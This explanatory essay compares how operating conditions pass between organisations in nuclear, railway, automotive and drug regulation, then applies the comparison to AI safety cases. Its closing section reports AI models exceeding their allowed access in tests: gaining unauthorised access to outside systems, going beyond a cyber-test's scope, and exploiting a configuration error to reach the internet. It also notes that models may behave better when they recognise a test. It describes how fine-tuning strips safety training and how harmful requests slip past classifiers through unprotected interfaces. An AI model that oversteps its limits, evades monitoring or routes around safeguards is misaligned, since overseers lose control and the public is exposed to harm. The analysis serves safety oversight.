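In mid-August Dominion was drafting requests to raise the limit to 77°F for four to eight weeks at both reactors, in case the Sound kept warming. Ambrosini and Kim report that losing both reactors at once would have had a significant effect on the region's electricity grid. The water cooled, so the NRC never faced the harder decision of whether to raise the limit with the analysis unfinished and the power supply at stake.

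### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

Despite the arguments over tenths of a degree, everyone at Millstone could read a thermometer and knew what the 75°F limit meant. Before the accident of 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl had a written limit that was neither easy to measure nor well understood.

The limit was on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of neutron-absorbing material in the core. Operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. Shortly before the explosion it was about half that.

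A low margin meant that most of the rods were almost fully withdrawn, which was dangerous because of how they were built. Each rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water also absorbs neutrons in this type of reactor, so the power there went up. With enough rods withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction at first.

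INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, re-examined the accident and put much more weight on the reactor's design than the group's first report had in 1986. The operators could not readily monitor the margin, because a computer took minutes to calculate it from measurements across the core. No automatic protection acted when the margin fell too low. The operators knew that it helped keep power evenly spread through the core, but nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

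The operators broke the rule, and INSAG-7 does not excuse everything they did that night. But a crew that believes a limit is there to keep power evenly distributed has little reason to abandon a test because of it. The designers could have changed the rods, as they did after the accident, or at least added an automatic shutdown at 15 rods, and either would have been much better than a written limit.

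### Which changes need approval

At Millstone, Dominion needed a licence amendment to raise the limit from 75°F to 80°F because the limit was in the technical specifications. Most of what a safety analysis report describes is easier to change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, as revised in 1999, the licensee needs prior approval only if a change would do any of the following.

- Require a change to the technical specifications.
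- Make an accident or an equipment malfunction more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse.
- Create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed.
- Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers against radioactive release.
- Depart from a method of analysis that the report describes and the design relies on.

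Swapping a pump for an equivalent model would normally require only a record kept on site. A pump that delivers less water might worsen the consequences of an accident, and one that can fail in a new way might meet the third condition.

Two letters about Millstone Unit 2 show changes approved within the company and a change sent to the NRC for approval first. Dominion Nuclear Connecticut's *Changes to Technical Specifications Bases* (2002) gave the NRC, "for information only", revisions to 19 sections of the bases, which explain the specifications. A committee at the site had already approved them under 10 CFR 50.59. Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's *License Amendment Request* asked for approval in advance to use a new method of calculating how much heat the fuel could produce before its centre melted. The company had concluded that this change raised a safety question the NRC had not reviewed.

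How a plant measures a quantity can matter as much as the limit set on it. At Unit 2, the instruction to use the highest thermometer reading was in the bases, not in the specification. When Dominion wanted to average the readings instead, in 2012, it submitted the change to the NRC along with a matching change to the safety analysis report. A company that made a similar change under its own procedures could alter the actual temperature at which the plant shuts down without changing the number in the licence.

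Under 10 CFR 50.59, the company that wants a change also judges whether the change needs approval. The main safeguard is the written evaluation, which NRC inspectors can read later. This safeguard fails if the company doesn't write an evaluation, as happened with the early fuel moves at Millstone Unit 1.

Britain arrived at a similar division by relaxing a stricter practice. EDF Energy, which runs the country's operating reactors, used to need ONR's agreement to change any operating rule that ONR had approved, however minor. In 2016 ONR reviewed this practice and found that it created unnecessary work for both sides. According to ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23*, the regulator would in future approve changes only to the rules most important to safety, so that inspectors could spend their time on matters that affect safety.

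The announcement gives no figures for the time saved, and none for how often ONR had refused or improved a minor change, which would have been better evidence. The decision still makes sense, because an inspector who has to approve every correction has less time for the few changes that could cause an accident. But it makes correct grading of the rules more important. If a licensee mistakenly places an important rule in a low category, it can now change that rule without ONR reviewing the change first.

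Temporary changes need an end date. ONR allows temporary operating rules, for example during an experiment or while a repair is pending, as long as they are consistent with the safety case. Its inspectors look for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time, because a licensee may be using them to avoid the full process for a permanent change.

A regulator may also need to change a limit when the operator has not asked, as the FAA does with airworthiness directives.

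### Grading enforcement

The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. Inspectors reported no findings from the 2012 shutdown at Millstone Unit 2, when the plant exceeded a limit and then did what the action statement required.

The NRC classed the problem with the fan at Unit 3 as a green finding. The instructions for testing the fan did not comply with an NRC rule on procedures, but the fault affected only the control room's protection against radioactive air, and the plant found and fixed it within days. The NRC treated the breach as a non-cited violation, which means it recorded the breach without issuing a formal notice of violation. It can do this when the significance is very low and the company has entered the problem in its own system for correcting faults. The company has 30 days to contest the decision.

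This gives companies a reason to record their own mistakes. If every breach led to a fine, staff would have more reason to argue that a test result was ambiguous. But a company may collect many small findings without much consequence, so the regulator has to notice when they form a pattern.

More serious findings bring more inspections. In February 2011 a faulty test of the turbine's control valves at Millstone's Unit 2 led to a white finding, which means low to moderate significance on the NRC's scale. Unit 3 received the normal level of inspection in 2012, but Unit 2 required an extra inspection, according to The Day's *NRC*. The NRC's *Millstone Generating Station* (2012) gives the results.

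ONR also considers how long a breach went undiscovered and whether the licensee failed to learn from an earlier one. It wants licensees to report breaches that show a real loss of control, but to set the reporting threshold high enough that ordinary fluctuations do not lead to many trivial reports.

Repeat events can be difficult to grade. After the February 2011 event at Unit 2, Dominion adopted a measure meant to prevent another, but a similar event happened that November. The NRC found that Dominion had broken the rule on corrective action, yet graded the finding green. It gave Dominion credit for further corrective measures and for acceptable performance between November 2011 and September 2012.

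## Passing conditions on to other organisations

Dominion could shut down Millstone Unit 2 because it both held the licence and ran the reactor. A supplier usually has no such control. Once a signalling company has sold its equipment, the railway runs and maintains it and may later modify it, but the supplier's safety case still depends on the railway doing these things as assumed. An AI provider is in a similar position when a deployer builds its model into a product.

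Aviation law deals with this problem by binding whoever flies the aircraft. In most other industries, no single rule binds the person at the end of the chain, so each organisation has to pass the condition on to the next. An organisation can fail to pass it on, or can pass it to somebody who cannot meet it.

### One condition, from the factory to the workshop

In the railway industry, a safety-related application condition is one that a product's user must meet for the product's safety case to hold. Suppliers need these conditions because they often write a safety case for a generic product before they know which railway will buy it. Once one authority has accepted the product, others can accept it without assessing it again. But the first assessors haven't seen the other railways, so the supplier has to record as a condition anything that depends on the site.

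For example, a train control computer can measure distance and speed by counting a wheel's turns and multiplying by its circumference. Suppose a workshop replaces a train's worn wheels, 850 mm in diameter, with new ones of 920 mm but leaves the old diameter in the computer. The train now travels 8.2% further with each turn than the computer calculates. When the computer calculates 160 km/h, the train is travelling at 173 km/h. After the computer has measured one kilometre, the train is 82 metres closer to the next stop signal than calculated, unless equipment on the track has corrected the computer's position estimate.

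*Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (Mayer-Buschmann, Spindler and colleagues, 2026) says that European rules require manufacturers to specify the checks needed when maintenance on other equipment affects train control. It gives a change in wheel diameter as an example.

Suppose the maker of a speed-measuring unit for trains puts three conditions in its safety case. The supply voltage must stay within a stated range. The unit needs a heated housing in places colder than −25°C. After any work on the wheels, the maintainer must enter the new diameter, to within 2 mm, before the train returns to service.

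The company that builds the train has to deal with all three conditions. It meets the first with its own power supply and cites the test report as evidence. It shows that the second does not apply, because the trains are for Sicily. It can't meet the third, because it won't be in the workshop when somebody changes the wheels, so it passes that condition on by listing it among the application conditions in its own safety case for the train.

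The railway company that buys the train receives the third condition and writes it into its maintenance instructions. If another company does the maintenance, the railway has to bind that company to the condition too. By the time the condition appears on a technician's checklist, it has passed through three organisations, and several years have gone by since an engineer wrote it.

The builder has replaced the second condition with a new assumption, that the trains will stay in Sicily. If the railway sells them to a Finnish operator 20 years later, the heated housing will matter again. The buyer will find out in time only if the builder recorded a minimum temperature for the whole train.

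The builder could also have done more about the third condition. Many railways have transponders fixed between the rails. If two of them are known to be 1,000 metres apart and the computer measures 924, it could warn the driver that the diameter entered is wrong. The technician would still have to enter the right figure, but safety would no longer depend on that alone.

### What EN 50129 requires

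EN 50129 is the main European standard for safety cases in electronic signalling. It has long required a system's safety case either to show that the system fulfils each condition inherited from its components, or to carry the condition forward as one of its own. In principle, therefore, no condition can be lost between two safety cases.

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, published the latest edition, *EN 50129:2026*, in May 2026. One clause covers managing application conditions and includes an example template for recording them. Another covers dependencies between safety cases. The significant changes listed in the foreword mainly concern testing, software tools and cybersecurity, and do not include application conditions.

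National standards bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, and BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, gives the same date for withdrawing the 2018 edition. When a railway modifies part of an older system, the new part may comply with the new edition while the rest complies with the old one.

The standard sets out the evidence a safety case needs, but mostly leaves open who should do the work. This matters for application conditions because "the user" of a railway product may be several organisations. In its 2024 draft of the new edition, CENELEC defined the railway duty holder as the body with overall accountability for operating the railway. It added that the owner, the operator and the maintainer sometimes share this accountability, by law or by contract. A condition about wheels addressed to "the user" could reach a leasing company that owns the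 train but neither operates nor maintains it.

EN 50129 also does not bind a railway by itself. Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues explain that European standards are generally not binding unless a law or a mandatory technical specification refers to them. Application conditions get most of their legal force from other parts of European railway law. The manufacturer must state the conditions and limits of use in a technical file. A railway company needs a safety certificate, and the body that manages the track needs a safety authorisation. Both organisations must, where appropriate, oblige others by contract to control risks. Each vehicle also has one registered entity in charge of maintenance, which has the same duty towards its contractors.

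For this to work, the railway has to be able to find the conditions. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Certification* (2024), a guideline for suppliers and the independent bodies that certify train control equipment, acknowledges that this has been difficult. Certificates usually confirmed that a product met the specification and referred readers to a chapter of the technical file, where the content and level of detail varied. European rules now require a common template, which the supplier fills in with the certifier's help. If they disagree about a restriction, the template should include both opinions. The entries must be detailed enough for the authority to decide whether to authorise the equipment, and for the railway to add the conditions to its safety management system, the procedures it uses to control its risks.

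One example entry, from Sweden, covers equipment that cannot read the train's running number and loading gauge (the space the train takes up) from an external device, so the driver can type them in instead. The entry classes this as a restriction on functionality but not on interoperability (the equipment's ability to work with other networks). That classification may be correct, but manual entry gives the driver an extra task and a chance to mistype, which the railway will have to cover in its training and procedures.

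In Ireland, the regulator requires the project to collect all the conditions that apply to its particular railway. O'Sullivan's 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* allows applicants to rely on safety cases for generic products, but only a safety case for the specific application can support an approval. Each chapter must detail its constraints, dependencies and assumptions. The project must keep its documents for the life of the equipment plus five years and give the relevant ones to any future owner.

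The checklist is less strict when a manufacturer is only placing vehicles on the market. Working with the railway that will run them is then "preferable" but not required, so the manufacturer may finish its list of conditions before anyone who has to meet them has read it.

### Too many conditions, and unclear ones

Signalling systems increasingly combine modules from different suppliers. *Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012), an article about practice at the signalling company Thales, argues that this makes clear safety boundaries between modules more important, and that application conditions can provide them. But each boundary adds conditions that somebody has to manage.

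Suppose a signalling project uses 40 products with 25 conditions each. The project team has to address 1,000 conditions, with evidence for each. If it settles three quarters of them in the design, the railway still receives 250. If railway staff misunderstand or overlook 1% of those, two or three conditions will fail without anyone noticing. The NRC had the same problem with long technical specifications, but here no regulator can shorten the list for everyone.

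An ambiguous condition can be more dangerous than a missing one, because both sides may believe they have dealt with it. Suppose a supplier writes that staff must test a backup circuit "regularly". The supplier calculated the risk of failure assuming monthly tests, but the railway tests once a year and marks the condition as fulfilled. As with the backup valve on an aircraft, the risk grows in proportion to the time between tests, so the dangerous combination of failures is about 12 times as likely as the supplier calculated.

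A condition can also be clear but too burdensome. A railway might buy a product and then discover that it must post a guard at every level crossing during a software update. Conditions like this can keep a useful product out of service or tempt staff to ignore them. The railway should ask for the full list of conditions before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another product or make the supplier change the design.

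Suppliers have a reason to pass on more conditions than they should, because writing a condition may take an engineer an hour, while redesigning a circuit may take months. Each extra condition also makes the supplier's safety claim easier to support and the customer's harder. A reasonable test is whether the customer can control the risk better than the supplier can. A condition on wheel diameter passes this test, since only the workshop knows which wheels it has fitted. A condition requiring drivers to notice and correct a known software fault would fail, at least when the supplier could fix the software.

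CENELEC's 2009 *Application Guide for EN 50129*, since withdrawn, gave more detailed advice, including diagrams for classifying application conditions and for managing the constraints that one safety case exports to another.

### Several suppliers sharing one computer

Railways usually buy signalling software together with the computer that runs it, and the supplier is responsible for both. Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues examine how several suppliers' software could run on shared, standard computers operated by another company. This would make updates easier and waste less equipment, but the software's safety cases would then depend on a company that did not write them and does not run trains.

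The proposal introduces sharing in steps. If all the software comes from one supplier, either the supplier or the railway could bind the computer operator by contract. Once several suppliers share the computer, responsibility for it moves to the railway. If several railways also share it, the operator needs authorisation from a neutral body and a contractual link to each railway's safety management system.

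Central responsibility makes sense because suppliers' conditions can conflict. One supplier might forbid any update to the computer until it has repeated its tests, while another requires security patches within 14 days. If the first supplier's tests take a month, the operator cannot satisfy both, even though each condition is sensible by itself. Someone has to see both sets of conditions and have the authority to make one supplier change its own.

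The proposal would also replace some written conditions with tests. Before installing its software, each supplier would check the shared computer against a common set of requirements. A supplier that needed something more could add a requirement and a test to the common set, although the aim is to avoid this where possible. A test is harder to misread than a written condition, and the operator can run it again after an update.

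Some suppliers already separate their software from the hardware to some extent, one product at a time. But the paper finds that current European rules do not support certifying software from several suppliers on a shared computer, and it recommends changing the rules.

### Car parts for an unknown car

Chip makers have a similar problem when they design a safety component before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. The chip maker assumes a context and lists its assumptions of use.

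Suppose a chip for electric power steering sends an error signal when it detects an internal fault. The chip's safety analysis assumes that the car will cut power to the steering motor within 10 milliseconds of the signal. The company that builds the steering system has to check that assumption against its own design. If its relay takes 30 milliseconds, the company can fit a faster relay, ask for a different chip, or show by a new analysis that 30 milliseconds is still safe in this car.

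This works like a railway application condition, but the customer can be harder to identify. A chip maker that sells through distributors may never learn which cars contain its product. It can publish its assumptions in a safety manual, but it cannot confirm that the right engineer has read them. ISO 26262 is also a standard rather than a law, so a supplier generally depends on its contracts to enforce an assumption.

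### Doctors and the drug label

American drug law strictly limits the supplier but leaves the user mostly free. Before a company can sell a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration has to find it safe and effective for particular uses, called indications, which appear on the label. Much like a safety case, this approval is conditional, because the evidence covers only certain patients, doses and illnesses.

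The company may not promote the drug for unapproved uses, but doctors may generally prescribe it for them (off-label prescribing). In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a set of cases, in which one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty over its promotion of the painkiller Bextra. The subsidiary had promoted Bextra for uses and doses that the regulator had declined to approve because of safety concerns, but doctors who prescribed it for the same uses did not break the law that the subsidiary broke.

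Off-label prescribing is common. David Radley and colleagues estimated that it made up 21% of American prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001, and that about three quarters of it had little or no scientific support. The indications would be a poor operating condition if they were meant to guarantee that patients take drugs only in the ways companies have tested.

But there is a good argument for not binding doctors to the label. A child or a patient with a rare cancer may need a drug that no company has tested in such patients, and the doctor, unlike the manufacturer, can examine the patient. Doctors therefore sometimes have information that justifies departing from the label, while pilots rarely have information that justifies exceeding a flap speed limit. Malpractice law, medical boards and insurers also put some limits on prescribing.

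### No blood test, no clozapine

Some drugs are too dangerous to leave decisions about their safe use to each doctor. A 2007 law lets the drug regulator require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which can make supply depend on certified prescribers, certified pharmacies or a test result. The legal duty falls on the manufacturer, which enforces the conditions by withholding the drug from doctors and pharmacies that don't meet them.

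Clozapine had a programme of this kind long before the law. It can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in a small share of patients it destroys most of the white blood cells that fight infection, so an ordinary infection can be fatal. When the drug went on sale in the United States in 1990, patients had to have a blood test every week, and the pharmacist could give them another week's supply only if the result was acceptable. A national registry listed patients who had reacted badly, so that another doctor would not restart them on clozapine by mistake.

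The manufacturer's registry had data on 99,502 patients by the end of 1994. From earlier experience, its researchers would have expected about 995 cases of the blood disorder and 149 deaths. They counted 382 cases and 12 deaths.

There seem to have been about 60% fewer cases than expected, and a smaller share of the people who became ill died. At the expected death rate of 15%, the 382 cases would have led to about 57 deaths. The lower death rate therefore accounts for the other 45 or so avoided deaths, as one would expect if weekly tests caught the problem early enough to stop the drug.

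This evidence is encouraging, but it does not isolate the programme's effect. There was no comparison group, the expected numbers depended on limited earlier data, and the researchers were reporting on their own company's registry. From 1991, doctors could also use a new drug that helps white blood cells recover. The tests still seem likely to have saved many lives, because doctors can see a falling white cell count before the patient becomes ill.

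The programme also limited access to clozapine. Some patients could not get to a laboratory every week, and some doctors avoided prescribing the drug because of the paperwork. In November 2024, advisers to the drug regulator voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirements were no longer necessary for safe use. The regulator ended the programme in 2025. The label still recommends blood tests, but a pharmacist no longer has to see a result before handing over the drug.

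### What makes a passed-on condition hold

While it lasted, the clozapine programme identified who would take on each duty, obtained their acceptance, gave them a practical way to comply, checked compliance and had the power to stop supply. The other arrangements have only some of these features.

European railways can easily identify who should receive a maintenance condition, because every vehicle has one registered entity in charge of its maintenance. A chip maker that publishes a manual can't do this when it doesn't know which carmakers will use the chip. Conditions also have to reach the new owner after a sale, so the Irish rule about handing over documents is more important than it seems.

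Acceptance means the recipient agrees to the condition itself. Railways have a formal step called safety acceptance, in which the final user accepts a product, but a railway can accept a signalling system without having read all 250 of its remaining conditions. Having a named manager sign for or refuse each condition would be safer. A refusal sends the problem back to the supplier while there is still time to change the design.

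Even a willing recipient may be unable to comply. The operator of the shared computer can't obey two suppliers with incompatible rules about updates, and a small railway may have no one who can run a test that needs the supplier's own tools. The supplier should find out whether the recipient can meet the condition before relying on it in its safety case.

Another American drug programme, for fast-acting forms of fentanyl, shows most clearly why a check is needed. These powerful opioids can stop the breathing of a patient who is not already used to opioids. From 2012, doctors who prescribed them to outpatients had to enrol, study the risks and pass a test. Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues examined the programme's own assessments and reported in 2019 that between 35% and 55% of patients in insurance data were not opioid-tolerant. The true share may be lower, because insurance records can miss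 some earlier opioid use. The programme had certified that doctors knew patients must be opioid-tolerant, but had not checked whether each patient was. In 2020 the regulator decided to require doctors to document each patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription.

A supplier's power to stop supply depends on what it sells. A patient needs more clozapine every week, so the pharmacist has a regular opportunity to withhold it. A signalling company has already delivered its equipment, so it can at most refuse to provide spare parts, updates or support. A company that runs software on its own servers can cut off a customer at once.

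Stopping supply can be dangerous, as shutting down a reactor can. Patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine may relapse badly. In November 2021, pharmacists struggled to get authorisation after the programme's computer system was replaced with a new version, and the regulator temporarily let them dispense the drug without authorisation. A supplier that plans to enforce a condition by cutting customers off needs to know beforehand what will happen to the people who depend on the product. It may also need a slower response for breaches that put nobody in immediate danger.

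## What AI safety cases assume about deployment

AI developers mostly publish their safety arguments under names other than "safety case". A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. In a risk report, a company considers its models together and argues that the danger from them is low. These documents also depend on assumptions about the deployment context.

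Two proposals from 2024 made assumptions about deployment an explicit part of the safety case. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors asked developers to justify their assumptions about the deployment setting, such as that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that companies which retrain the model will keep to their agreements. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues likewise tied the claim of safety to a given operational context.

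Clymer's team also sorted safety arguments by what they rely on: the model being unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards stopping it from causing one, or the model being trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could. A company can order its staff to keep a safeguard running, but that kind of order can't make a model trustworthy.

Anthropic tried out a full argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This kind of argument depends on somebody noticing when a new model falls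 outside the scope.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

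### What developers take for granted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mainly covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic expected substantial use "by the general public, by major governments, and by major technology companies", including rival AI developers. It acknowledged that it knew less about how these outsiders would use the model than about its own staff's use.

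This gap matters for a claim about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment through external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". Part of the reason is presumably that customers give the model fewer chances to do serious damage than Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic can find out what access its own staff give the model, but a customer that connects it to the controls of a power station may not tell Anthropic.

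The safeguards depend on the model. Opus 4.6 ran with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had only channels for reporting vulnerabilities and training to avoid harmful answers. The safety argument therefore holds only if the classifiers are running on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 is too weak to require them. Some customers may use a model without these restrictions. Anthropic vets them by hand for "organizational legitimacy, compliance with our policies, and information security practices".

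Tools and permissions affect how much harm a misaligned model could do. In February Anthropic said it would consider a catastrophic act of sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and operated only "in contexts where humans are heavily involved in reviewing and iterating". It would consider one highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. People therefore had much more code to review, though it is unclear from that figure how carefully they reviewed it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, also lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access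 to sensitive resources.

An assumption about permissions can be false without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which the search had missed.

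Customers who can retrain a model can also undo its safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. Tests of the original model provide little evidence about such a version. In February Anthropic separately assessed some variants of its own models, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. A customer's retrained version also needs a separate assessment, unless the safety case assumes that customers cannot retrain the model.

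Safeguards on a company's servers are useful only while the model's weights stay there, so a safety case that relies on them assumes that the weights won't be stolen. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4.6 included "controls to prevent theft of model weights", but its 2025 policy did not require this level of security to stop state hackers who specifically targeted the company. The safety case can therefore assume only that most thieves will fail.

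The number of tasks a model does matters for the same reason as the number of crane lifts, but it can grow much faster.

| Assumption | Who can measure it? | Who can control it? | What can they do if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted people use the model without classifiers | The provider, if it logs every route | The provider | Withdraw access |
| Classifiers run on every other route | The provider, with test requests | The provider, or a company that hosts the model | Close the route |
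| The model has only the tools and permissions analysed | Whoever connects the tools | The provider for its own staff, the deployer elsewhere | Remove permissions or stop the task |
| Customers cannot train away the safeguards | The provider, while it hosts the model | The provider | Withdraw the retrained version |
| Use stays within the amount analysed | The provider | The provider, with caps | Slow or refuse requests |
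| The weights stay secure | Nobody reliably, because a thief may leave no trace | The provider, against most attackers | Very little, because nobody can recall a copy |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Testers, roughly | The developer, before release | Add safeguards or withdraw the model |
| The model has no dangerous goals | Nobody directly | Nobody, by means of a rule | Contain or stop the model |

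The first five assumptions can become operating conditions much like those in a nuclear licence. Weight security can too, but it has to rely almost entirely on prevention, because no action statement can bring a stolen model back within its limits.

### How the assumptions change before release

A model's setting changes several times before the public uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this period into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

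During research, OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors everything they do. It does not yet trust alignment, its word for a model behaving as its developers intend, to prevent harm on its own. Employees then use the model on real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. At this stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After release, it also has to deal with users who want the model to cause harm.

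The model's disposition matters more as OpenAI gives up control of its environment. A review between stages is a sensible place to check that disposition, because evidence from an isolated environment may not apply to a model with access to source code.

The stages before release need their own safety arguments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment of the most serious risks to released models and, in some cases, to internal use. Yet the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened during an internal test in July 2026, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible.

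In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

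OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. This would have saved little time in September if the delay was in deciding to give the instruction. The system now also pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which may be the more important change. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

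### Setting and disposition

In February Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". In August it claimed that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". These are conclusions that Anthropic supports with tests and reasoning, but anyone who deploys the model has to take them as given.

A developer could not comply with a rule that its model must not have dangerous goals, because it can't directly observe those goals or correct them on demand. At Millstone, Dominion couldn't cool Long Island Sound either, but it could measure the water temperature and shut the reactor down at a set limit. Developers have no reliable way to measure a model's dispositions, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that this happens more than the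 company believes.

An operating condition can still limit the effects of a bad disposition. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). It was running without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally available models.

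Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. This does not change Mythos 5's disposition, but a model that behaves the same way should now be unable to harm anyone outside the test. Rules like this bind people, who can follow them. Such rules can also require new alignment tests after retraining, or forbid certain uses until the evidence improves.

What a model can do depends partly on the setting in which it is used. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A test of one agent could easily miss what 10,000 can do. A developer that uses its tests to argue that a model can't do something therefore needs a condition on how many agents may work together, with what tools and for how long.

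### Limited capability or working safeguards?

In METR's review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

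The reviewers thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

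This limits how well operating conditions can protect the conclusion. If the risk is low because of safeguards, a rule that keeps them running also keeps the risk low. METR (2026) had earlier summarised Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 as applying when security and monitoring safeguards are present, and a company can check that they are. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough, the company can obey every rule about safeguards and still invalidate its safety case by training a more capable model.

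There are signs that this could happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements in capability. The company also had an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that had not been through all the tests the company runs before deployment.

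A condition on capability would therefore have to require new tests before a more capable model enters use, and the tests would have to be hard enough that a model could still fail them. If a model failed, the developer would wait or add safeguards. In August, for example, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

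### A route around the safeguard

Classifier coverage is one of the easier assumptions to turn into a rule, but the obvious rule is wrong. If users send a hypothetical model 1,000 harmful requests a month and its classifier stops 99% of them, 10 succeed.

Now suppose that 5% of the harmful requests arrive through an old interface where the classifier does not run, and that the model answers them all. The classifier still checks 950 requests and misses 9.5. The other 50 succeed too, which makes about 60. If u is the unprotected share of harmful requests, the number that succeed each month is

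1,000 × [0.01 × (1 − u) + u] = 10 + 990u.

If the safety case can tolerate 20 successes a month, u can be at most 10/990, or about 1%.

Improving the classifier would help little, because 50 of the successful requests never pass through it. Even one that stopped 99.9% of the requests it screened would leave about 51 successes. Halving the unprotected share to 2.5% would reduce the total to about 35 with the original classifier.

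The provider might now write a clear, easily measured rule that no more than 1% of traffic may bypass the classifier. In practice it would measure the share of all traffic, because it usually can't tell which requests are harmful until something has checked them. Suppose the model handles ten million requests a month, and 50,000 of them, or 0.5%, use the old interface. If everyone with a harmful request discovers that interface, all 1,000 harmful requests succeed, which is 50 times the number the safety case allows. The unprotected share of all traffic rises only to about 0.51%, so the provider is still obeying its rule.

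Past traffic is a poor guide because people, unlike the seawater in a heat exchanger, can change their behaviour in response to the safeguard. Someone who wants a weapon may try one interface after another to find the weakest. The condition has to be that no unprotected route is open to such people, however few have used one so far.

Anthropic had a gap of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, when its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the problem did not appear in the usual records.

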